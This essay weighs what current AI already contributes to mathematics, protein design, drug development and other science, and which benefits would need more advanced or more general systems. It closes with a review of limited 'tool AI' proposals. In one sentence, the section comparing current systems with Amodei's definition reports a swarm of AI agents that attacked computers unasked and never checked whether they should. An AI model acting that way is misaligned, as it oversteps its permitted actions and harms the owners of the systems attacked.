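A derivation is a chain of reasoning from accepted premises to a conclusion, such as a mathematical proof. It requires only thought, so AI can do it from start to finish. AI systems now often write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Once a proof passes, the theorem is as certain as its axioms, and people only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

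In most other subjects, the premises include facts that somebody has to observe. Mathematicians can prove that an outbreak will die out if each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. But the proof doesn't show how many people someone with a new strain of flu infects. Health officials have to count cases to find that out.

Reasoning from known facts can still help scientists decide what to test. An AI that had read the early papers on CRISPR, for example, might have suggested using it to edit genes years before anyone did, though someone would have had to edit a gene to learn whether the method worked.

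### Simulation

In a simulation, researchers use a model's predictions in place of measurements. AI can build the model and run it millions of times, often far more cheaply than a laboratory could make the measurements. But AI cannot show that the predictions are right using the model alone, so researchers must compare them with real measurements that the model did not learn from. If the model predicted those accurately, its predictions for similar cases count as evidence, with about the same margin of error.

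Predicting protein structure is the best-known success. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had determined in laboratories over several decades, and its developers then entered it in a blind contest to predict structures that nobody had yet published. A chemist can now use a high-confidence AlphaFold prediction to choose where on a protein a drug might attach, without first spending months measuring the protein's shape. This works because the same physics governs how familiar and unfamiliar proteins fold.

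Predicting what a protein does is harder. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a model for this task. In a comparison with entries in UniProt, an expert-maintained database, 27 biologists preferred the model's predictions 79% of the time. This is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, since a wrong explanation can still persuade an expert. A separate evaluation found that the model did well on proteins longer than 150 amino acids, gave mixed results at around 100, and did poorly on shorter ones. Less than 0.5% of its training data consisted of chains of 50 amino acids or fewer. Its predictions may therefore be decent evidence about long proteins but little more than guesses about short ones.

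A protein model's good score on a computer test may not carry over to the laboratory. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says such tests "are often of limited value" because it is unclear whether a higher score makes a model more useful in practice.

Survey responses are harder to simulate than protein folding because opinions change with events. A researcher describes a person to a language model, such as a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio who rents her home, and asks it to answer a question as she would. Repeating this with a thousand descriptions produces what looks like an opinion poll. This costs very little and may help a pollster find confusing questions before a real survey. But a model trained on last year's text may be badly wrong about public opinion on a tax that the government proposed this morning.

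Adding more simulated people does not fix this. If the model's answers are off by *b* on average, and a share *p* of its *n* simulated people support the tax, the poll's typical error is

√[*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

Suppose *b* is 8 percentage points and *p* is about half. A thousand simulated people give a typical error of 8.2 points, and a million give 8.0. A poll of a thousand real people, chosen at random and answering honestly, has a typical error of 1.6 points.

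Simulated answers can still help pollsters learn more from a given number of real ones. A pollster could have the model predict the answer of everyone on a large, representative list, then interview 400 of them, chosen at random. The pollster would then use the average gap between the predictions and the real answers to correct the model's estimate for the whole list. If the model predicts 60% support across the list and 58% among the 400, but only 50% of the 400 are in favour, the gap is 8 points and the corrected estimate is 52%.

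How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts differences between individuals. If it accounts for half of the variation in people's answers, the 400 interviews are about as informative as 800 would be without the model. If it accounts for a tenth, they are about as informative as 444. The pollster cannot know how well the model predicts without doing the interviews.

### Experiments and automated laboratories

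In an experiment, researchers make something happen and measure the result. AI can choose the experiment, write the protocol, control the instruments and interpret the readings, but physical processes such as cell growth still have to take place. Scientists check the result by repeating the experiment and by running controls, which are samples whose outcome they already know. The result counts as evidence if the instrument measured what they intended and the effect appears again.

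Interpreting a measurement can take much longer than making it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a routine check of a compound's identity and purity. The instruments need a few minutes per sample, while a chemist typically spends half an hour to an hour on the analysis. Claude Opus 5, working from a contract laboratory's raw files, finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, partly because other work came up.

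Claude also proposed adding heavy water as a follow-up test to see which signals disappeared. The laboratory had already run this test. When given the file, Claude first reported that all four suspect signals had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Current systems can therefore already suggest a sensible next experiment and interpret the result, although a person still had to carry out this one.

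Robots could take over the laboratory work, but so far they do only a few kinds of it. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories staffed by AI, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive, and robots that handle real chemicals can cause accidents that software cannot.

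### Protein design

Protein design suits AI unusually well because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. The usual task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target. Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking or activating it.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets tested. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gave the detailed results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In August, Anthropic had published a larger trial in which two outside companies made and tested designs from two Claude models.

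| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2: new small proteins for 5 targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| GPT-6 models: new sequences for the binding loops of 6 nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| GPT-6 models: new sequences for fragments of 5 therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |
| Claude models: new small proteins for 15 targets | 1,320 | 354 (26.8%) |

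The antibody tasks have much higher rates because the models started from proteins that already bound their targets. For entirely new proteins, Anthropic puts the typical rate today at 10 to 15%. RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design, achieved 19% in its original paper, but these figures are hard to compare because they come from different targets. Even within Anthropic's trial, the rate ranged from 0% for one target to 90% for another.

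Both companies' systems relied on specialised models. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, while specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the designs to test. Claude ran existing design programs for up to 12,500 hours of processor time in a single session. It chose where on each target to aim and which candidates to refine, and an Anthropic employee then ordered the proteins. The general-purpose models mainly replaced the experts who would otherwise spend days or weeks operating these programs.

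An 11% success rate is still useful. A laboratory would need to test about nine designs for each binder it found, compared with five at 19% or four at the rate Claude achieved. When it can test hundreds at once, the extra tests raise the cost but hardly delay the project.

The time left to save is also limited, because laboratory tests still take weeks. If a project needed three weeks of design and three of testing, and AI cut the design to two days, the cycle would fall from six weeks to a little over three. Instant design would save only another two days. A more capable system would help mainly by needing fewer rounds of testing.

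Laboratory tests are necessary because some designs fail. None of Claude's 90 designs for a bacterial protein with a smooth surface was confirmed to bind to it. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, an inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks, but the generally more capable Mythos Preview did not. Anthropic could not explain why. On a computer benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but laboratories have yet to confirm that result.

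Anthropic points out that doctors do not ordinarily use these small protein binders as drugs, and that even for common kinds of drug, finding a strong binder is only the first step in developing a medicine.

### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined a survey of 637 American and British scientists with records of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

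About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output.

These are scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The direction is still plausible because it matches what scientists use AI for. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's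 *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the Anthropic report found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they consider hardest.

The implications of a growing backlog for advanced AI depend on what causes it. If laboratories lack robots, technicians and money, a more intelligent system would only lengthen the backlog. If scientists lack good ways to choose among their hypotheses, or experiments that settle several at once, it could help a great deal. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations. Codreanu told Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that tasks AI may not yet do well still constrain discovery, which is consistent with both.

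In an OpenAI survey of 250 scientists, 97.6% expected AI to bring an important discovery in their field sooner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the question was about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the answers are forecasts and do not show that research has sped up.

### Amodei's forecast for biology

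Amodei answers the objection about data by describing AI as a "virtual biologist" rather than just a tool for analysing results. It would also produce data, by designing and directing experiments and inventing new ways of measuring. This is a good answer in principle, but it makes his forecast depend on how many experiments laboratories can run.

He credits most of biology's progress to roughly one major discovery a year, and claims that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He cites evidence that they depend on talent, and argues that most of them do not depend on one another, so many teams of AI could pursue them at once. He thinks hundreds may be possible just by connecting facts that biologists already have.

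The result depends on how the discoveries combine with the rest of biology. Suppose they account for exactly half of progress and everything else continues at its old speed. If the two halves add up, ten years would bring 50 years' worth of progress from the faster half and 5 from the slower, for a total of 55, which is within Amodei's forecast. If instead each advance needs a discovery and then an equal amount of time to turn it into a treatment, making discovery ten times as fast would make the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and ten years would bring about 18 years of progress. Amodei avoids this result by assuming that the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the discoveries.

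Amodei expects a tenfold increase rather than a hundredfold one because some experiments have to wait for others. Suppose a treatment takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting six months and building on the last. No number of AI researchers could finish it in less than two and a half years, but with enough laboratories they could develop a thousand treatments side by side. This is why he can take seriously the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years while strongly doubting 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundredfold increase, but the longer period leaves time for more rounds.

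He also points out that successful drugs generally reach patients, whereas society is slow to adopt many other technologies that work. He concludes that if clinical trials are short enough, powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the five to ten years after it arrives. The advances he has in mind, which McCarty lists in *Levers for Biological Progress*, include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

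### How short could a clinical trial be?

Drug developers usually test a drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs that it works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* (2026) puts the average time to develop a drug at roughly 10 to 15 years. Amodei thinks a drug that works very well could be developed in about one year.

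He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge trials to distinguish its effect from chance. A standard rule of thumb supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual threshold, a trial needs about

16/*d*²

patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,600 patients per group. An effect of one full standard deviation requires only 16, and a hospital might find them in weeks.

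A trial that small would still leave doctors knowing little about the drug's dangers. With 16 people taking the drug, there is nearly a one in five chance of missing a side effect that harms one patient in ten. To be reasonably sure that a side effect harms fewer than one in a thousand, researchers need to give the drug to about 3,000 people and see no cases. They might accept more uncertainty for a cure for pancreatic cancer, but not for a pill that healthy people take for decades.

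Some benefits also take a long time to appear, however large they are. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators cleared in nine months and, he thinks, could have cleared in about two. COVID was unusually well suited to fast trials, because infections were so common that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the groups. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia would have to follow healthy people for years, even if it worked perfectly. Amodei accepts that ageing research faces the same delay, noting that scientists could double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers and not know it yet.

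Bureaucracy also causes some of the delay, according to Amodei, and Anthropic says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development are more about policy and operations than science. Governments could remove those obstacles without waiting for advanced AI, and doing so would also speed up the development of drugs designed by people or current AI systems.

### Failed drugs

About one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, according to a common estimate that prg-sh (2026) repeats in notes on OpenAI's life-sciences model. Amodei allows for "a few tries" and expects developers to test many drugs in parallel. If each of 30 candidates has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 96%. But candidates for the same disease are often based on the same theory of its cause. If that theory is wrong, all 30 will fail, and thousands of patients will have spent years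 taking drugs that did not help them.

AI could also reduce failures by predicting them. Amodei hopes for cell and animal experiments, and perhaps simulations, that predict more accurately what a drug will do in people. Even a moderately accurate test would be valuable. Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidates work, and that a laboratory test passes 80% of the working drugs and 20% of the rest. It would pass 8 good drugs and 18 bad ones, so the success rate in human trials would rise from 10% to 31%. Developers would run 74 fewer trials but lose two good drugs.

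To trust the test, developers would need to check it against drugs whose effects in people they already know. Cancer researchers have many past trials to use for this. Amodei says a faster test matters most for ageing, but no drug has been proved to lengthen human life by decades, so if the test predicted that a drug would do so, developers would have no comparable drug to check the prediction against.

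### AI-designed drugs in human trials

The clearest trial result so far is for rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes it as the first drug for which generative AI found both the compound and its target, the protein TNIK.

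*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a randomised phase 2a trial. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Over 12 weeks, it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those given placebo. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* adds that side effects were about equally common in all groups, including placebo.

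This result is encouraging, because patients with the disease usually lose lung capacity and rarely regain it. But the trial split 71 patients among several doses and a placebo, so a few unusual patients could have shifted a group's average. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. AJMC says the drug needs larger and longer trials.

The phase 2 trial of admilparant, another drug for the same disease, took place at 79 sites in 17 countries, according to CHEST Physician's *Admilparant phase 2 results raise hopes for combination treatment in pulmonary fibrosis*. Its investigators expected phase 3 results in late 2026 for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and in 2027 for a related group of lung diseases. AI could help find suitable patients and analyse the results, but researchers would still have to wait for the disease to progress in the placebo group.

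Insilico's researchers report in *AI Meets IPF* that they now take an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a compound ready for development, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. By these figures, AI saves 17 to 35 months at the design stage. A process that would otherwise take 12 years would still take about nine to ten and a half. The same researchers wrote in 2025 that no drug from AI-powered discovery had yet made it through clinical testing.

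## Which benefits need more advanced systems than today's

If current systems could find a cure in the same year and at the same price as better ones, the cure would be no reason to build better ones. Advocates who say that "only advanced AI" would bring a benefit can mean any of three things:

- The never claim: without advanced AI, no amount of time or money would produce the benefit.
- The lifetime claim: people with weaker AI would get there eventually, but too late for those now living.
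- The cost claim: weaker means would work, but at a price that nobody would pay.

The claim that people could never achieve some benefits without advanced AI is the hardest to support. People discovered antibiotics and landed on the Moon without AI, and it is difficult to show that they could not reverse ageing in a thousand years. The best candidates for such benefits are those that depend on Smith's "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for anyone to understand. But finding such a pattern may not take a system more intelligent than a person, since AlphaFold found one in proteins and can do little else.

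The cost claim fits benefits that need a lot of routine mental work. A country would need 2 million tutors, each seeing five children a day, to give 10 million schoolchildren an hour of daily tutoring each. AI could do it for far less. But today's AI is already cheap, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen about a thousandfold, so the cost claim often supports AI that companies already sell. The claim is stronger for work that needs rare ability in huge quantities, such as that of a million first-rate biologists. A rich country could train many more biologists, but that would take decades, so time would be as much of an obstacle as money.

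Most of the serious arguments depend on the claim that, without advanced AI, some benefits would come too late for people alive today. Amodei forecasts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten, which assumes that biologists would eventually make the same progress without it. Bostrom compares developing advanced AI to a dangerous heart operation. The patient accepts it because he will die soon without it, but he would be foolish to accept it if a safe treatment were coming next month.

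The strength of a lifetime claim depends on when the benefit would arrive with advanced AI and when it would arrive without it. Suppose a treatment for ageing would arrive in 20 years with advanced AI and in 60 years without it. The people who need advanced AI are those who would otherwise die between those dates. That excludes most 85-year-olds, who would die before the treatment arrived even with advanced AI, and many small children, who would live to receive it without advanced AI. If better use of current systems brought the later date forward from 60 years to 30, only people with 20 to 30 years left to live would still need advanced AI. Progress with current systems can therefore greatly weaken the claim without making it false.

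### Two questions to ask about a benefit

An advocate can test the claim that a benefit needs more advanced AI by asking which input is scarce, such as ideas, data, money, staff or time, and whether more capable systems would relieve the shortage. Running more copies of today's systems doesn't count, since anyone with enough computers can already do that.

Progress on a famous open problem in mathematics is limited by a shortage of ideas, which more intelligence directly relieves. The definitions are in textbooks, no experiments are needed, and a computer can check the answer.

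Research on reversing ageing faces at least two obstacles. Scientists do not know which of the many changes in an old body cause its decline and which merely accompany it, and a more capable system might work that out years sooner. They also need evidence that a treatment works in people, who have to grow older before anyone can tell, and more intelligence would help with only part of that. Ageing is still the best example of the lifetime claim, because the search for a treatment could otherwise outlast the people waiting for it.

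Schools could get most of the benefit of a tutor for every child from current systems. Tutoring requires patient individual attention, which is scarce because adults' time is expensive, and current systems can supply much of it. They can explain fractions as often as a child likes, and in the Turkish trial, a chatbot much weaker than today's did little harm to learning once it gave hints that teachers had prepared. Many children still lack a device, a reliable connection or an adult who keeps them at their lessons. A more capable tutor might be better at seeing why a child keeps making the same mistake, or at understanding a six-year-old who speaks a language with few written texts.

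Listing "ending malaria" as a single benefit of advanced AI combines a problem that more intelligence mostly could not solve with one that it could help solve. Health workers already have insecticide-treated bed nets, quick blood tests, effective drugs and two vaccines, but they need money, staff and transport to deliver them to remote villages. AI could help plan the routes, but ordinary software already does that well enough. Advanced AI could be more useful for inventing a drug against parasites that have evolved resistance to existing drugs, because that takes new ideas.

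Particle physicists lack data, and to get more they need a larger accelerator. CERN's proposed successor to its present machine would need a tunnel about 91 kilometres long, and its first stage would cost around 15 billion Swiss francs. Mukunda doubts that superintelligence would remove this kind of obstacle. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". More intelligence would help little with digging the tunnel, but it might make the tunnel unnecessary, for example by finding a way to accelerate particles over a much shorter distance. Physicists would still have to build that machine and show that it worked.

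### What AI proved in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that more capable systems can produce results that earlier ones did not. Kai Williams (2026) describes the rapid progress in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. No language model had previously settled even a somewhat famous problem. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October the company released 706 significant results at once.

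On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …,

and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. This limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. A standard formula predicts about 50,849,235 primes below a billion. There are 50,847,534, so it misses by only about 1,700. The hypothesis guarantees that the miss for primes below any number *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

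Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. Code of that length could contain an error or prove a statement that only resembles the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both within a day. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

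Mathematicians had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and they can now use those results without assuming it. The proof is so long and rough that they cannot yet tell whether it contains ideas that would help elsewhere.

Nobody had obtained such proofs from the models of 2024, although anyone could try the problems. Models had become more capable by the time of the proofs, but companies were also spending far more on these problems, and people contributed a good deal. Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. To measure what the model added, Anthropic could give an older model the same guidance and computing time and see whether it found the proof.

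These proofs also give little support to the claim that such results would never come without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI brought the theorem forward by months at most. Otherwise the gain could be decades, since Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that even an AI-assisted proof might not come until 2050.

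Expert forecasters were also too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that by 2025 AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. After the Navier–Stokes result, they gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. No one should now be very confident that a particular theorem is beyond the next generation of AI.

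The same reasoning applies to other work that people can do and check on a computer, such as finding faster algorithms. It is much weaker for subjects that need measurements. For example, engineers cannot learn how rough the inside of an old pipe is from a proof about the equations of fluid flow.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann proof the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Kai Williams takes that view seriously but thinks it could be completely wrong, because skill in mathematics may not carry over to much else. He imagines a world where AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. In Anthropic's protein trial, the more capable model failed on one target where the weaker one succeeded, which is some reason to think ability is uneven in this way. But the trial tested only two models, and it cannot show what a much better system would achieve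 in biology.

### Benefits that people have not yet taken up

Even if some benefits need better AI, others may depend on people using the AI they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from getting people and firms to adopt those products. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden advance in the models does not produce an equally sudden change in hospitals or schools.

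Electricity shows why adoption can take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory to suit the work. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters but changes nothing else about how it works may be at the same early stage.

Surveys from 2026 show wide but often shallow use of AI. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Only 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, and another 45% expected it to within five years.

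Some workers also get much more out of AI than others. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 59% of Anthropic's staff said AI cut a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that AI agents at Anthropic now work six times as many hours as its employees.

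Other workers would gain a great deal from current systems if they could close that gap with training and better tools, but they probably cannot close all of it. Many of Anthropic's staff write software, which suits AI unusually well, and they can use unreleased models. The time savings are also self-reported, and employees of an AI company may overestimate them.

Some people don't want AI in their work. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans. According to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75% rated AI at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own jobs. A more capable model might not change their minds, and it could make those who fear for their jobs more reluctant.

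The same survey asked Americans to choose their three biggest hopes for AI. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that the most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, at 48%, while 23% chose making everyday life easier. The most common hope is therefore also one of the benefits most likely to need better systems.

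Slow adoption matters less for finding a cure than for most other uses of AI. Millions of people have to change how they work for AI to make office work more productive, but only a few laboratories have to use it well to find a drug, and patients can benefit from the drug without using AI themselves. Unused capability in offices is therefore good evidence that the economy could gain a lot from current systems, but little evidence about whether those systems could cure Alzheimer's.

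### If capability stopped rising today

Many benefits would keep growing for years even if developers never released a more capable model, as long as people could keep using current ones and companies could keep making them cheaper and building products around them. Programmers would get better at working with AI. He and colleagues found that most of the gain at one company came with accumulated use. Schools could build tutors that give hints instead of answers. Mathematicians would have hundreds of new results to study, and laboratories could test proteins that current models design.

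Suppose a hospital's clerks could hand half of their work to current AI but so far hand over only a tenth. Using the current model fully would raise the share from 10% to 50%. A better model might be able to do 75% of the work, but if the clerks still handed over only a fifth of what it could do, the share would rise only to 15%.

Advocates of better models can reply that the clerks might then use more than a fifth. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking, and one that can learn a job from a short explanation needs less help from the hospital's technical staff. Greater capability could therefore speed up adoption, though it could also slow it for a while if managers put off reorganising the office because they expect next year's model to make their plans obsolete.

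Other benefits would stop or come much later. Projects that take weeks of unsupervised work would remain impossible to automate wherever current models lose track of the goal or make one error that ruins the rest. Mathematicians would have to find other ways to solve problems that current models cannot. Nobody knows whether biologists who use today's models well could find the ideas still needed to reverse ageing. If they could, a freeze would cause little delay, but otherwise it could lose most of the decades that advanced AI would have saved.

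### A threshold that moves

What counts as "more advanced than today's AI" changes each year. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, the length increases 8 to 16 times in a year. METR also estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably in large part because of AI itself.

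Someone who argued in December 2025 that existing AI was good enough would have been arguing against building the systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis. An advocate who now lists such proofs among the benefits of powerful AI is citing something that less advanced systems have already delivered. A fixed definition of powerful AI helps with both problems, and Amodei's from 2024 is specific enough to compare with the systems of December 2026.

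| Amodei's property | Current systems |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Yes in mathematics, but the evidence is much weaker in biology and writing |
| Every interface a remote worker has, used with more skill than the most capable people | They have the main interfaces, but their skill is uneven |
| Does tasks of hours, days or weeks alone, and asks when something is unclear | Hours and often days, but with unreliable judgement about when to ask |
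| Controls tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Yes for software, but few laboratories have robots for them to control |
| Millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person | They have the speed, and companies run very large numbers of copies |
| Copies work separately or together | Yes, in large teams of agents |

Current systems are closest on speed, copying and teamwork, which depend mostly on hardware and software engineering. They are furthest from having top-level skill across most fields and the judgement of a good employee. The swarm of agents that attacked computers without being asked to could clearly work together, but did not check whether they should attack. The laboratory equipment is a separate problem, because somebody would still have to buy and install the robots even if models improved.

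Few of the promised benefits require all six properties. A system that helped reverse ageing would need to be brilliant at biology, but not at writing novels. One that completed month-long programming projects would need reliability more than Nobel-level insight. Anyone arguing for a system with all six properties has to show that they develop together, or that some benefit needs them all. Otherwise, each benefit is an argument only for the improvement that would bring it, which might require a few months of further progress rather than a "country of geniuses".

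### What insiders and the public expect

Anthropic's staff are much more confident than the public that the missing abilities will come soon. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff and 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

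The two groups largely agree about what AI can do now, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey. The pollsters questioned 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August. They put the question about discoveries to a new sample of the public in late September, and the figure rose from 39% to 44%. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem between the two polls may be part of the reason, though the survey cannot show this.

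Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model. The median member of the public's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. PyTorchKR notes that beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference. This fits the evidence on adoption, since employees already report much larger time savings. So part of the disagreement about the future may come from people's different experiences of AI at work today.

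Neither group is a neutral judge. Employees see the newest models before anyone else, but they have chosen to work at a company whose value depends on rapid progress. The public sample came from people who had signed up for online surveys, and the researchers left out "don't know" answers, which made up between 12% and 21% of the responses to each question. The superforecasters' poor record in mathematics is a reason not to dismiss the employees' view, but it does not show that the employees are right about medicine.

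Dan Williams observes that the best arguments against imminent superintelligence dispute how fast and how far AI will change the world, but mostly accept the direction of change. The lifetime claim depends on speed. Even a Nobel-level discovery may take a long time to help anyone. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could use CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place, and the first regulator approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. At that pace, a medical discovery that AI made in 2030 would reach patients in about 2041.

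## Whether specialised or limited AI could deliver the same benefits

Even if a cure needs better AI than today's, it may not need AI that can do everything. A system could be superhuman at chemistry and useless at law, or it could answer any question without acting on the answer. Several researchers have proposed such designs, and most claim that theirs would bring nearly all of the benefits with much less danger.

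### Four proposals

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). He would prohibit systems that match or exceed the most capable people in all three, at least until developers can show that the systems are safe. He calls all other systems "tool AI".

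| What the system has a lot of | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least worrying |
| Generality | A small language model | Among the least worrying |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Among the least worrying |
| Two of the three | A brilliant general system that only answers questions | More useful, but hard to manage |
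| All three | AGI or superintelligence | Do not build it |

Aguirre compares AI tools to a chainsaw, which can injure its user but is not dangerous in the way a pet tiger is. Under his proposal, a developer would have to estimate how likely a tool was to fail, and justify the estimate, before the tool could act by itself. To enforce the limits, governments would cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and would hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties.

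In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre writes that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. He sees no need for Amodei's datacentre full of geniuses, because the world already has millions of talented people who could achieve far more with better tools. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but he does not estimate the delay.

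When he wrote in March 2025, he could say that general systems still needed constant human oversight. Current systems can work alone for days and have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove. They probably already have all three properties to a considerable degree, so his proposal would now mean removing abilities from products that people use.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) imagines a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited job such as translating a document, designing a circuit or planning an experiment. One service would build new ones. Together they could do anything an AGI could, at a superintelligent level, but no single system would have to pursue broad goals of its own. Drexler expects efficiency to help keep each service to its job, because computing power spent on anything else is wasted.

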